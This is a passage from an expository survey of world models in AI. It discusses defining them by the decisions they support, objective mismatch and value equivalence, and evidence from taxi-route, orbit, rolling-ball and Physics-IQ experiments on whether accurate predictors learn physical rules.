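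Chu and colleagues also warn that aggressive enforcement can make a model less responsive to actions. They report no experiment on this, but the effect is plausible. A cup that never moves can't pass through anything or gain energy, so training only with a penalty for violations would reward a model for keeping everything still. Results from He and colleagues suggest that the trade-off is avoidable. They added a consistency term while still training the model on the outcome of each action, and the error of individual predictions fell slightly, from 0.0348 to 0.0340 for pushed cubes. That error should have risen if the model had stopped responding to actions.

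The most difficult objection is that useful models often break these laws. Many physics engines let solid objects overlap slightly to calculate how hard they push each other apart. A strict ban on overlap would disqualify some of the programs that researchers use as the standard for physical correctness. Ha and Schmidhuber's model of *Doom* was inaccurate but still good enough to train a controller.

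A reasonable version of the view therefore has to tolerate some violations, and physics alone doesn't determine how large they can be. An overlap of one millimetre makes no difference to a robot clearing cups from a table, but it could ruin the plans of a robot fitting a peg into a hole with half a millimetre to spare. Chu and colleagues themselves measure a world model's value by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. By that standard, a violation matters when it would lead someone to choose the wrong action.

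## The view that a world model is defined by the decisions it supports

Chu and colleagues judge a world model by the decisions it makes possible because the usual standards don't allow comparisons. A vision researcher may judge a model by its frames, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether an agent performs better with it, so both can report strong progress without anyone knowing whose model is better. But the decisions a world model supports are a measure of its value, and a model can count as a world model without supporting any. Chu and colleagues accept that a weather emulator with no planner attached can be a simulator in their sense.

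*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as a world model only if its predictions support work such as planning, evaluating policies or producing training data for a robot. Generating plausible video is not enough. On this view, the video model has a world model of the coffee cup if a person or a machine can use its predictions to decide how to handle the cup.

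### Simulating what an agent could do

*Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main goal of a world model is to simulate "all actionable possibilities" of the real world, so that an agent can reason and act with a purpose. In the paper's example, a self-interested person sees somebody crying and imagines the possible outcomes before deciding whether to help. Helping might be exhausting, it might stop the tears, or the other person might keep crying but be grateful.

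A machine would do this by running rollouts for each plan, starting from its belief about the state. Each plan then gets a score, summed over the possible futures:

score(plan) = Σ P(future | belief, plan) × (rewards along the way + value of the final state)

The agent acts on the plan with the highest score. The world model supplies only the probabilities, while the rewards and values come from the agent's goal. The agent can therefore use the same model for a new goal if the model's probabilities are good enough for that goal too.

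The computer scientist Yann LeCun, of New York University and the company AMI Labs, wants world models for the same purpose but would build them differently. In a lecture at Brown University, *World Models: Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026), he defined a world model as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome. He listed video generation systems, generative models and world simulators among the things that world models should not be.

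LeCun objects that a generator has to predict every detail, including irrelevant or unpredictable ones. He prefers a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which turns observations into abstract representations and predicts the next representation instead of the next picture. V-JEPA 2-AC, the model that Mehta and Baviskar tested on sliding objects, is a JEPA. LeCun illustrates abstraction with a trip from his office to Paris. At the top level, the planner needs only the fact that a taxi to the airport gets him closer to Paris. A lower level works out how to get down to the street and find a taxi. The plan doesn't depend on what the traffic will look like, which nobody could predict.

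An abstract representation can also leave out too much. A network could make prediction trivial by giving every observation the same representation, so developers also train it to keep its representations informative. Neither aim is tied to a task, so the network might still discard the level of the coffee. Yu and colleagues note that models of this type usually have no stated set of rewards or values for checking what they have kept.

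Xing and colleagues, by contrast, describe world models as generative and would train them against actual observations. If a world model is defined by the decisions it supports, this disagreement is about engineering, and either design could succeed.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with a person reaching for a cup. The person anticipates the cup's weight and shapes their hand before touching it, and this anticipation is coarse and rarely a mental picture. The survey separates three levels of capability and gives a test for each.

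A *plausible* model preserves the structure that matters for the task, such as where the cup is and whether it persists behind a jug. Testers measure the errors in these properties at each step of a rollout. A *controllable* model also has the intervention sensitivity that Chu and colleagues ask for, checked against real transitions that were not in its training data. An *actionable* model changes a decision and improves the result:

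average result with the model > average result without it

Both sides of the comparison must use the same controller and computing budget, or extra computing power might explain the gain. Wang and colleagues add that success at the top level doesn't prove success at lower levels. For example, a model might help a robot spill less coffee without tracking the cup when it is out of sight.

### Why the purpose should decide

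Any finite model leaves things out. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, call representing the world in all its complexity "a hopeless endeavor". The average error across an image's pixels is a poor guide to which omissions are acceptable. The grain of a table affects thousands of pixels, while whether an opaque cup on the table is full of coffee affects none until somebody moves the cup. A robot needs to know whether the cup is full and can ignore the grain, but the grain matters more to somebody making an advertisement for the table.

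Which facts a world model should keep depends on which predictions somebody wants from it. Almost every fact about a kitchen matters for some prediction, and even the wood grain affects what the next frame looks like. Saying that the model should track the state, meaning whatever matters for what happens next, therefore doesn't settle which facts to keep.

Judging systems by the decisions they support also makes rival systems comparable. A video generator and a JEPA have no common output, but a planner can use either one to handle the same cups. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) scores the result by *regret*, which is the expected value of the best available action minus the expected value of the action the planner chose.

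The comparison is fair only if the systems attempt the same job. Yu and colleagues therefore ask developers to declare a "decision contract" that names the tasks, the policies, the available actions, the time horizon and the intended use. A claim that a model can choose between single pushes of a cup over the next five seconds is specific enough to check. They ask this only of developers who say their models will help machines act. For models meant to make video, they accept video quality as the right measure.

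This definition also includes models that produce no pictures. MuZero, a program that learns to play games, searches through possible moves using a learned model that predicts rewards and values but never reconstructs the screen. A definition based on generation would exclude it, even though it plans with a learned model, as Sutton built Dyna to do.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the point with three imaginary models of a robot picking up objects. The first makes excellent video but shows much the same smooth grasp whatever command the gripper receives. The second draws flawed textures but correctly predicts whether a grasp will touch and lift the object. The third makes no pictures but supports accurate planning. The first model would rank highest for picture quality but lowest for usefulness in making decisions.

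### Objective mismatch

People often train a model to predict accurately and then use it to choose actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a name to the problem this creates. The two stages pursue different objectives:

training: maximize the sum of log P(next state | state, action) over the recorded data

control: maximize the expected reward of the chosen actions

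The training objective doesn't include reward, so it penalizes an error that ruins a plan no more than an equally improbable prediction that makes no difference.

Lambert and colleagues studied two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure run. They collected 1,000 models of the cart and 2,400 of the runner, and compared each model's accuracy with the reward a planner earned by using it. The planner tended to earn more with more accurate models when they measured accuracy on data from expert runs, but they found no clear trend when the data covered the whole range of states.

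They also built an extreme case by taking a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and searching for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without hurting its accuracy. The altered model earned 98, although its accuracy on held-out data rose slightly. The planned actions were similar with both models except around one moment, but that difference was enough to spoil the control.

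The researchers deliberately searched for this failure, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. The 3,400 models are better evidence about that, and they show a partial mismatch, with accuracy still a useful guide near expert behaviour. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that later research has often found no correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of the actions chosen with it.

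One possible remedy is to give the most weight in training to situations near the best route to the goal. In Lambert and colleagues' cart task, this helped when data were scarce. However, it requires knowing the best route in advance, and performance fell when the training cases were too close to that route. A planner also needs some information about bad actions to reject them. If its model has never learned that hard pushes spill coffee, the planner can't avoid a hard push for that reason.

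### Value equivalence

An earlier paper from the group behind *Proper Value Equivalence* gave a precise account of which errors are harmless. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, begin with functions that assign each state a number, which can stand for how good it is to be there. Given such a function v and a policy, a model yields an expected value for each state:

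expected value = average of [reward + γ × v(next state)]

The average covers the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow. The discount γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and functions if they give the same expected value in every state, for every policy and function in the set, even if they differ in every other way.

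Suppose a robot clears cups from a table by dropping them down a chute. The chute sends 80% of the cups to bin B and 20% to bin C, but the robot's model has these probabilities reversed. Both bins have padding, so a cup that lands in either is worth 10. Leaving out discounting and any other rewards, the value of using the chute is:

true value = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10

model's value = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 10

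The model is badly wrong about where cups go, and it does no harm. Then somebody removes the padding from bin C. Cups that land there now break and are worth 0:

true value = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

model's value = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2

The robot can also carry each cup by hand, which is slow but safe and worth 5. It should use the chute, which is worth 8. A planner with the reversed model values the chute at only 2, so it carries the cups, for a regret of 3 per cup. Neither the model nor the chute has changed. In general, the model undervalues the chute by 0.6 × (value of B − value of C), which is zero only when the two bins are equally good. The main objections to the definition also start from this dependence on what somebody happens to want.

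A wrong value doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. If cups in bin C came out chipped and worth 5, the chute's true value would be 9 and the model's figure would be 6. Both are higher than 5, so the planner would still use the chute. Value equivalence is therefore stricter than this decision requires.

The idea is most useful when a model is too small to get everything right. Imagine that the robot's model can store only one probability for two chutes, the chance that a cup goes left. The kitchen chute sends 80% of cups left onto padding, and the rest break. The hallway chute sends 20% left, but it has padding on both sides. If nine in ten of the recorded drops were in the hallway, the probability that best fits the recordings is:

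0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

With that number, the planner values the kitchen chute at 2.6 and carries cups it should drop. Storing 0.8 would fit the recordings worse but would give the correct values for both chutes, 8 in the kitchen and 10 in the hallway. Grimm and colleagues proved that, as in this example, the best-fitting model in a limited class may not be value equivalent to the real environment even when another model in the class is.

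### How many models are good enough

When both bins were worth 10, any probability of landing in bin B gave the right value, so every model of the chute was acceptable. Adding a second value function, in which C is worth 0, leaves only models where 10 × P(B) = 8, so P(B) must be 0.8, which is the correct probability.

Grimm and colleagues showed that this holds more generally. Adding policies or functions can shrink the set of acceptable models or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it. For a world with S states, A actions and known rewards, they also put a limit on how many independent quantities in the transition model remain free:

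free quantities ≤ S × (S × A − m × k)

Here m is the number of policies and k is the number of functions, counting only those that aren't combinations of the others. With 10 states and 4 actions, the limit is as follows.

| Policies | Functions | Free quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 300 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 |
| 4 | 5 | 200 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |

Because the two numbers multiply, each new function rules out more when there are more policies. With 10 states, there can be only 10 independent functions, so two policies can never bring the limit below 200. More functions wouldn't help, because two policies can't separate the effects of four actions.

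If the set includes every policy and every function, only a perfect model of the environment qualifies, and if the available class of models doesn't contain one, no model does. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) restates this result and adds the converse, that narrowing the set of purposes allows more models to qualify. When a model has to be right for every possible purpose, the decision-use view therefore requires complete accuracy. This makes Xing and colleagues' goal of a general-purpose world model very demanding, because the more possibilities and goals the model has to cover, the less it can leave out.

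*Proper Value Equivalence* still lets models ignore some details by considering only value functions that give the long-run reward of some policy in the actual environment. Even if the value functions of every policy are included, many imperfect models remain acceptable, and the best policy in any of them is also the best policy in reality. Such a model could get the pattern on a tablecloth wrong, as long as the pattern never affects the reward.

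The guarantee holds only for one set of rewards. The reversed model of the chute would have qualified while both bins had padding, but not once the padding was gone. But many systems have a fixed goal, such as winning a game. Under mild assumptions, training MuZero reduces an upper limit on how far its model is from proper value equivalence, which helps to explain how it can plan well without predicting the screen. A change to MuZero based on this connection led to a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

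### From convincing pictures to better plans

Yu and colleagues argue that video model researchers have run into objective mismatch again by measuring clip quality and then making claims about control. They arrange tests in a ladder of eight levels to show which claims each can support. Each level is listed below with a question about the cup.

| Level | What it tests | Question about the cup |
|---|---|---|
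| L0 | Visual plausibility | Does the clip look real? |
| L1 | Prediction of recorded futures | Does it match what happened next in a recording the model hasn't seen? |
| L2 | Semantic alignment | Asked for a hand pushing the cup, does it show that and not a hand pushing the jug? |
| L3 | Physical plausibility | Does the cup stay solid, and does the coffee fall downwards? |
| L4 | Action controllability | Does a harder push change the result in the right way? |
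| L5 | Reward, value and outcome | Is the predicted chance of a dry table correct? |
| L6 | Policy evaluation and ranking | Does the model rank ways of handling cups in the same order as real trials? |
| L7 | Planning and policy improvement | Does a robot that plans with the model spill less? |

A model that ignores the action, like the one that predicted the same landing for the falling cup for every push, could do well from L0 to L3. It could match most recordings at L1 if the people in them usually pushed equally hard. L4 is the first level where such a model must fail, because the tester changes the push and checks whether the outcome changes correctly. Yu and colleagues therefore call L4 a strong candidate for the minimum interventional requirement on a model meant for decisions.

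An L4 test needs the real results of different actions from the same starting point, which recordings of people pushing cups carefully can't supply. The tester also has to choose which features to compare, such as the cup's position or whether it spilled. If both bins are padded, it doesn't matter which one a cup lands in, so a test could reasonably leave that out, but without the padding this omission would hide the most important error. So even at L4, the tester has to state what the model is for.

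A model can respond correctly to pushes and still misjudge how likely a spill is, which is why outcomes have a level of their own. Ranking policies correctly at L6 is better evidence still, but only about the policies somebody tested. A planner searches for whatever scores best in the model, and the search may lead it to actions that no tester tried and that the model wrongly favours. Yu and colleagues measure this with an exploitability gap:

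gap = reward the model predicts for the optimized policy − reward it really earns

In Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* experiment, the controller trained with the model's randomness almost off survived an average of 1,893 fewer steps in the actual game than in the model. Yu and colleagues looked at roughly forty recent works on planning, policy evaluation and training data, and found essentially none that reported such a gap.

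L7 gives the most direct evidence that a model is useful for making decisions, but a good result also depends on the planner, the reward estimates and the training data. Yu and colleagues therefore want L7 results to be reported with results from L4 to L6, which help show what the model itself contributed. They also warn that the levels don't form a single scale, since a model that produces poor images, or none, may still work well for planning.

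They would rather report a score for each level than one overall number. If a ranking needs a single number, they suggest setting pass marks at L4, L5 and L6 and giving a total of zero to any model that misses one. In their example for a robot handling objects on a table, a model must order the effects of actions correctly at least 70% of the time and rank pairs of policies correctly at least 75% of the time. Scores from L0 to L3 don't count toward the total, so better pictures can't make up for wrong predictions about what a push will do.

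## Does accurate prediction show that the rules were learned?

The case for treating a good enough generator as a world model rests on what a perfect predictor would have to learn. Real models are only nearly perfect, so it matters how much a model can fail to learn while its predictions still look excellent.

In an extreme case, a program can predict accurately without having learned any of the rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. A column is a legal move as long as it has room. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random each time, without keeping track of the game, will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

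Vafa and colleagues also proved, for worlds with a finite number of states, that a model has recovered all the rules if it allows exactly the legal moves after every possible history. Accuracy of 99% isn't enough to show this, because a model could reach it by knowing the rules and making a few mistakes or, as in this game, by guessing.

### Taxi routes without a map

In a hypothetical town, North Street and South Street are parallel and both one-way eastbound. Each has five corners, and a short two-way street joins each corner to the matching corner on the other street. A driver who starts at the west end of North Street can reach the second corner of South Street by going "east, south" or "south, east". The driver has the same options from there either way, so a model with the right map must allow exactly the same continuations after both routes.

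The model must also tell different corners apart. At the second and third corners of South Street, a driver can go north or east, so checking only the next turn can't distinguish them. "East, east" is also legal from both. But "east, east, east" is legal only from the second corner, because from the third it runs off the end of the street. A tester would have to look at least three turns ahead to catch a model that confused the two.

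The 1950s Myhill–Nerode theorem generalizes this idea. If two states of such a system really are different, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues used the theorem to design two tests of a model's map.

The *compression* test compares two routes that end at the same place. A pair scores 1 if the model allows exactly the same continuations after both routes, and 0 otherwise.

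The *distinction* test takes routes to two different places and looks at the shortest continuations that separate them, such as "east, east, east" in the small town. It has two scores:

recall = share of the truly separating continuations that the model treats as separating

precision = share of the continuations the model treats as separating that truly are

In both tests, a model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

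Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on driving directions in Manhattan. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but each training example gave only a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east, east". One model was trained on the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, another on routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on 91 million random routes.

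All three models did well at ordinary navigation. Given new pairs of start and destination, they produced legal routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. They did much worse on the new tests.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location readable by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
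| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with altered lengths | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The distinction test is somewhat unfair to the model trained on shortest routes. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would never predict a legal but wasteful turn, so it would reject many of the continuations in the test and have low recall. The compression test doesn't have this problem. In these experiments, a "place" means the current intersection and the destination, and the shortest route between them doesn't depend on how the driver got there. Except where routes tie for shortest, a perfect predictor would pass every time, while the actual model scored 0.10.

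The researchers then tried to reconstruct a street map from routes generated by the model trained on random routes. Their program kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could, but the resulting map still had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. To check whether random errors alone could explain this, they took correct routes and changed turns at random, at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model is unlikely to have learned the right map and merely made occasional mistakes.

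The faults also had practical effects. In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's turn with a random legal one, as if the driver had met a closed road. A legal route to the destination always remained. The columns show how often they forced a detour at each turn, and the entries show the share of the model's routes that were legal.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
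|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A model that had seemed nearly perfect failed on almost a third of its routes when the researchers forced a turn at 1% of steps. The model trained on random routes did far better. This supports the view that varied training data fixes the problem, but random detours also make any trip look more like that model's training data. When the researchers instead forced the legal turn that this model rated least likely, again at 75% of steps, only 51% of its routes were legal.

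General-purpose language models had similar trouble in 2024. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about how three people were sitting. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues could be true, and its compression score was 0.21. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is mainly of historical interest, but the lesson about testing still applies. The models had passed the usual tests, and even a successful probe for the current location did not mean that a model would treat two routes to that location alike.

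### A model of orbits and the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets very accurately from the fact that their orbits are ellipses, but he couldn't explain why the orbits had that shape. Isaac Newton later explained it with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, which also explained much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits had also learned Newton's law.

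Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

Their test assumes that someone who knows a rule needs only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on it. They trained the model further, a step known as fine-tuning, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly.

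They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, and used a search program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of test cases, which they called galaxies. Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
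| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

In three of the five, the force doesn't depend on distance. The search returns the best combination of sines, exponentials and so on that it can find, even if the predictions fit no simple formula, so these formulas shouldn't be taken as rules the model follows. A comparison with a very simple predictor is better evidence. That predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities and relied on the two most similar examples. The same search found Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

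Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. The test is weak evidence about what current models can do, because it covered only five solar systems and all three models have successors that are much better at mathematics.

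There have been two detailed replies to the main experiment. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the experiment but left the trained model unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear readout of the raw input and 0.05 after full fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network had lost much of its information about speed and distance but kept its information about mass.

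Internò and colleagues blame narrow data, because every star in their copy of the fine-tuning set had the same mass. That may well explain the poor force predictions for our solar system, which has only one star. It explains the five strange formulas less convincingly, since Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass by a factor of up to ten in that part of the experiment.

The reply does show that fine-tuning is an unreliable way to find out what a model already contains, and that it can even make a bad model look good. When Internò and colleagues fully fine-tuned networks that had failed to learn a simulated supernova, the error in estimating the gas's energy fell from 140% to 18%. But the successful orbit probe shows only that the information was present, not whether the model would rely on it when learning something new, which was the original question.

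*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different fault in the original model, which received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. Nothing in this encoding indicated that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. The model had to learn this, and did so only roughly (R² = 0.86). A model that can't measure distances precisely has little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

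Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the model learned to handle its own errors. They used simpler simulations of one planet and one star, and linear probes to test what the model represented. The results depended on how many past positions the model received as input.

| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse, R² | Force, R² |
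|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

Newton's method needs only two positions, because they give the planet's place and velocity, and the force then gives the change in velocity. The model given 100 positions represented the ellipse, as Kepler would have, much more accurately than the model given two. It also predicted better, since fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore led the model away from the Newtonian solution.

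This is a problem for inferring rules from accurate prediction, although the argument from optimal prediction is still correct. All the stars in these simulations have the same mass, so an orbit's shape, together with the planet's place on it and direction of travel, determines the planet's velocity. An optimal predictor could therefore find the next position either by calculating the force on the planet or by continuing its ellipse. But if another star passed by and pulled the planet off its ellipse, adding a second force would still give the right path, while continuing the old ellipse would not.

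### Moving balls inside and outside the training range

The orbit models learned from coordinates. In November 2024, Kang, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance published a similar study of video generators, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained the generators from scratch on simulated videos of simple shapes, so they knew the exact rules and everything the models had seen.

In one very simple task, a ball rolls across the screen at a constant speed, and the model has to continue the video after three frames. The researchers trained models with 22 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million videos, then measured the ball's speed in the generated frames. For speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest model trained on the most data had an average error of 0.012. This was almost perfect, since measuring the speed in real simulator footage already gave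 an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427.

More data and larger models did not steadily reduce errors outside the range. The middle-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. The pattern was similar for two balls colliding and for a ball falling along a curve.

In one experiment to find the cause, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on very slow and very fast balls. When shown three frames of a ball moving at a medium speed, the model tended to speed the ball up or slow it down until it resembled a training example. When the gap between the slow and fast speeds was smaller, the model usually kept the speed right.

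In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model on fast balls moving in both directions and tested it on slow ones. Sometimes a slow ball rolling right suddenly turned round and rolled left, which never happened with a model trained only on balls moving right. They suggest that the model sometimes treated a video of a ball moving left as the closest match. That explanation is tentative, because the training balls moving right were closer in velocity to the slow ball. But a model that had learned that balls keep their velocity would not have reversed the ball.

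The models also copied appearances from their training data. When a model trained on red balls and blue squares was given a video of a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square as soon as it began generating frames, and it turned a red square into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests. By comparing other pairs of properties, the researchers found that the models gave most weight to colour, then size, then speed, and least to shape, even though colour doesn't affect how the objects move.

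The results were much better for new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used scenes in which a red ball and four other kinds of object, chosen from eight, fall and collide. They kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
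|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced abnormal videos 24% of the time, so model size helped too. The number of training videos rose with the number of combinations, so their effects are hard to separate, but Kang and colleagues recommend increasing variety more than volume.

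These models are tiny by current standards, so their results don't establish what Google's or OpenAI's latest generators can do. But the experiment does show that an almost perfect score on cases like the training data isn't enough to conclude that a model has learned a law, even a one-line law with millions of training examples. Repeating the experiment on a commercial generator is hard for outsiders because they don't know which speeds, objects and combinations its training videos contained.

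### Comparing generated video with real experiments

Researchers can still test commercial generators by filming an experiment and checking whether a model predicts the outcome. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* with a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 experiments, including one in which a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. A model receives the last frame of a video's first three seconds, or several frames from those seconds if it can use them, usually with a written description. It then generates the next five seconds.

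The score depends on where, when and how much things move, and on how closely the pixels match. Even a perfect model couldn't match every detail, since two runs of the same experiment are never identical. The researchers therefore filmed each experiment twice, and a video scores 100 if it matches the first take as closely as the second take does.

In January 2025 the best score was 29.5, for Google's VideoPoet. OpenAI's Sora got 10.0, the lowest of the eight entries, although its videos looked the most realistic. When a language model that can watch video had to pick the generated clip out of a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Motamed and colleagues found no significant link between realism and the physics score across the eight entries.

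Sora's score is partly due to its frequent cuts to another shot, which lower the score but are unrelated to physics. But some errors clearly did concern physics. In one experiment, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. In the video from Runway's generator, a candle appeared when the flame touched the water and the match lit it, though each frame was convincing. The models also had some successes, such as VideoPoet's video of paint smearing on glass.

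Those are old models, and the benchmark had faults too. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos. One prompt described a paintbrush turning on a rotating platform, when only the brush was turning. In 59 videos, the scoring picked up movements that weren't part of the physical effect. The original formula also gave some experiments more influence than others.

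Rädsch and colleagues corrected these faults and tested six newer generators, including Sora 2 and Grok Imagine Video, on both versions of the benchmark. The two rankings agreed only moderately (Kendall's τ = 0.46, where 1 means the same order), which roughly corresponds to four of the 15 pairs of models switching order. Small differences on the original leaderboard are therefore poor evidence that one model has learned more physics than another. Scores on the corrected benchmark also can't be compared directly with the 29.5 from 2025, because the formula is different.

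Even with the corrections, realistic output doesn't show that a model has learned physics. The candle in the glass of water is wrong under any scoring formula. But the corrections show how much care it takes to measure a model's knowledge of physics.

Written prompts can also give away the result. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple in a generated video may fall because the prompt described the fall. Rädsch and colleagues want a prompt to give enough information for a person to predict the result, without stating it.

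Other benchmarks check whether a video looks physically possible, without comparing it with a real recording. *Towards World Simulator* introduced one with 160 prompts. *WorldModelBench* (2025) marks videos as passing or failing on five laws, including gravity and the rule that solid objects don't pass through each other. Its version of Newton's first law is that objects don't move without external forces. Taken literally, this rule would fail the rolling balls in Kang and colleagues' simulator, which correctly keep moving with no force on them. A video can also pass all five checks while showing the wrong outcome, for example if the dominoes beyond the rubber duck fall naturally when they should stay standing.

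Video generators seem to have improved since the first Physics-IQ scores. Google's Veo 3 did well on several of Wiedemer and colleagues' physics tasks, and *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) credits it with realistic gravity and momentum for a basketball bouncing downstairs. But a bouncing basketball is among the most familiar sights in video, so we would expect a good clip whether the model had learned the rules of physics or was only imitating similar footage.

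### Are these tests fair?

The best reply from defenders of generators is that the experiments used small models and narrow data, and several results support it. Training on random routes produced a far more robust navigator than training on shortest routes, and training on more combinations of objects removed most of the physical errors in Kang and colleagues' scenes. With a better choice of input and training method, Liu and colleagues found forces that the original orbit experiment had missed. When models are trained on a large part of the world's video, their data also includes balls moving at almost every speed, so most everyday scenes lie well within its range.

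However, the reply makes success depend on what the training examples cover, which is a weaker claim than saying the model has learned the rules. Someone who knows that a ball keeps its velocity doesn't need examples at every speed. The difference may rarely matter to a person making videos, but it matters more to an engineer who wants to know how a new machine will behave, because nobody has filmed that machine yet.

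Another complaint is that some of the tests require perfection. In the compression test, a pair of routes fails if the model gives a single illegal turn a probability of 2% after one route and 0.5% after the other. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also describes the threshold as a weakness, and tests models with deliberately difficult sequences instead. A low compression score on its own could therefore mean that the model has a good map with many small errors. But the detour experiment needs no threshold, and the share of legal routes fell from 99% to 8% when a tenth of the turns were forced. The rolling-ball errors were also measured by size, not against a threshold, and they were about 35 times larger outside the training range.

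Finally, people also predict from past cases. Kang and colleagues note that scientists took centuries to formulate Newton's laws, while even a child can guess what will happen in everyday situations by combining past experiences. If a child has a world model, predicting from past cases seems a poor reason to deny that a generator has one.

This is a good argument against requiring a model to have found general laws, but it doesn't justify every kind of copying. The simple predictor in the orbit experiment used only the two nearest examples, yet its predictions followed Newton's law because it compared cases by mass, position and velocity. Kang and colleagues' generators compared cases by colour first. Reasoning from cases can work well when the similarities matter physically, as it does for a child who has watched many balls roll and doesn't expect a blue one to become a square.

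### Results that would count for each side

Kang and colleagues' design offers a clear test if researchers keep the range of training speeds fixed while they increase the amount of data and the size of the model. If errors outside the range fell towards the errors inside it, that would be strong evidence that models trained for prediction learn the rule. Errors outside the range have stayed roughly flat so far, but the models tested had fewer than half a billion parameters. If those errors stayed flat in models hundreds of times larger, it would be hard to maintain that a model eventually learns the rule as its predictions improve.

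The best evidence that the orbit model learned Newton's law would be agreement between different methods. A probe should find the force in the unchanged model, changing that internal value should bend the predicted orbit as the law requires, and fine-tuning on varied data should produce the same law in every sample. Internò and colleagues have supplied only the probe. If the model kept predicting ordinary orbits perfectly but continued the old ellipse after another star had passed, that would be good evidence that it had not learned the law.

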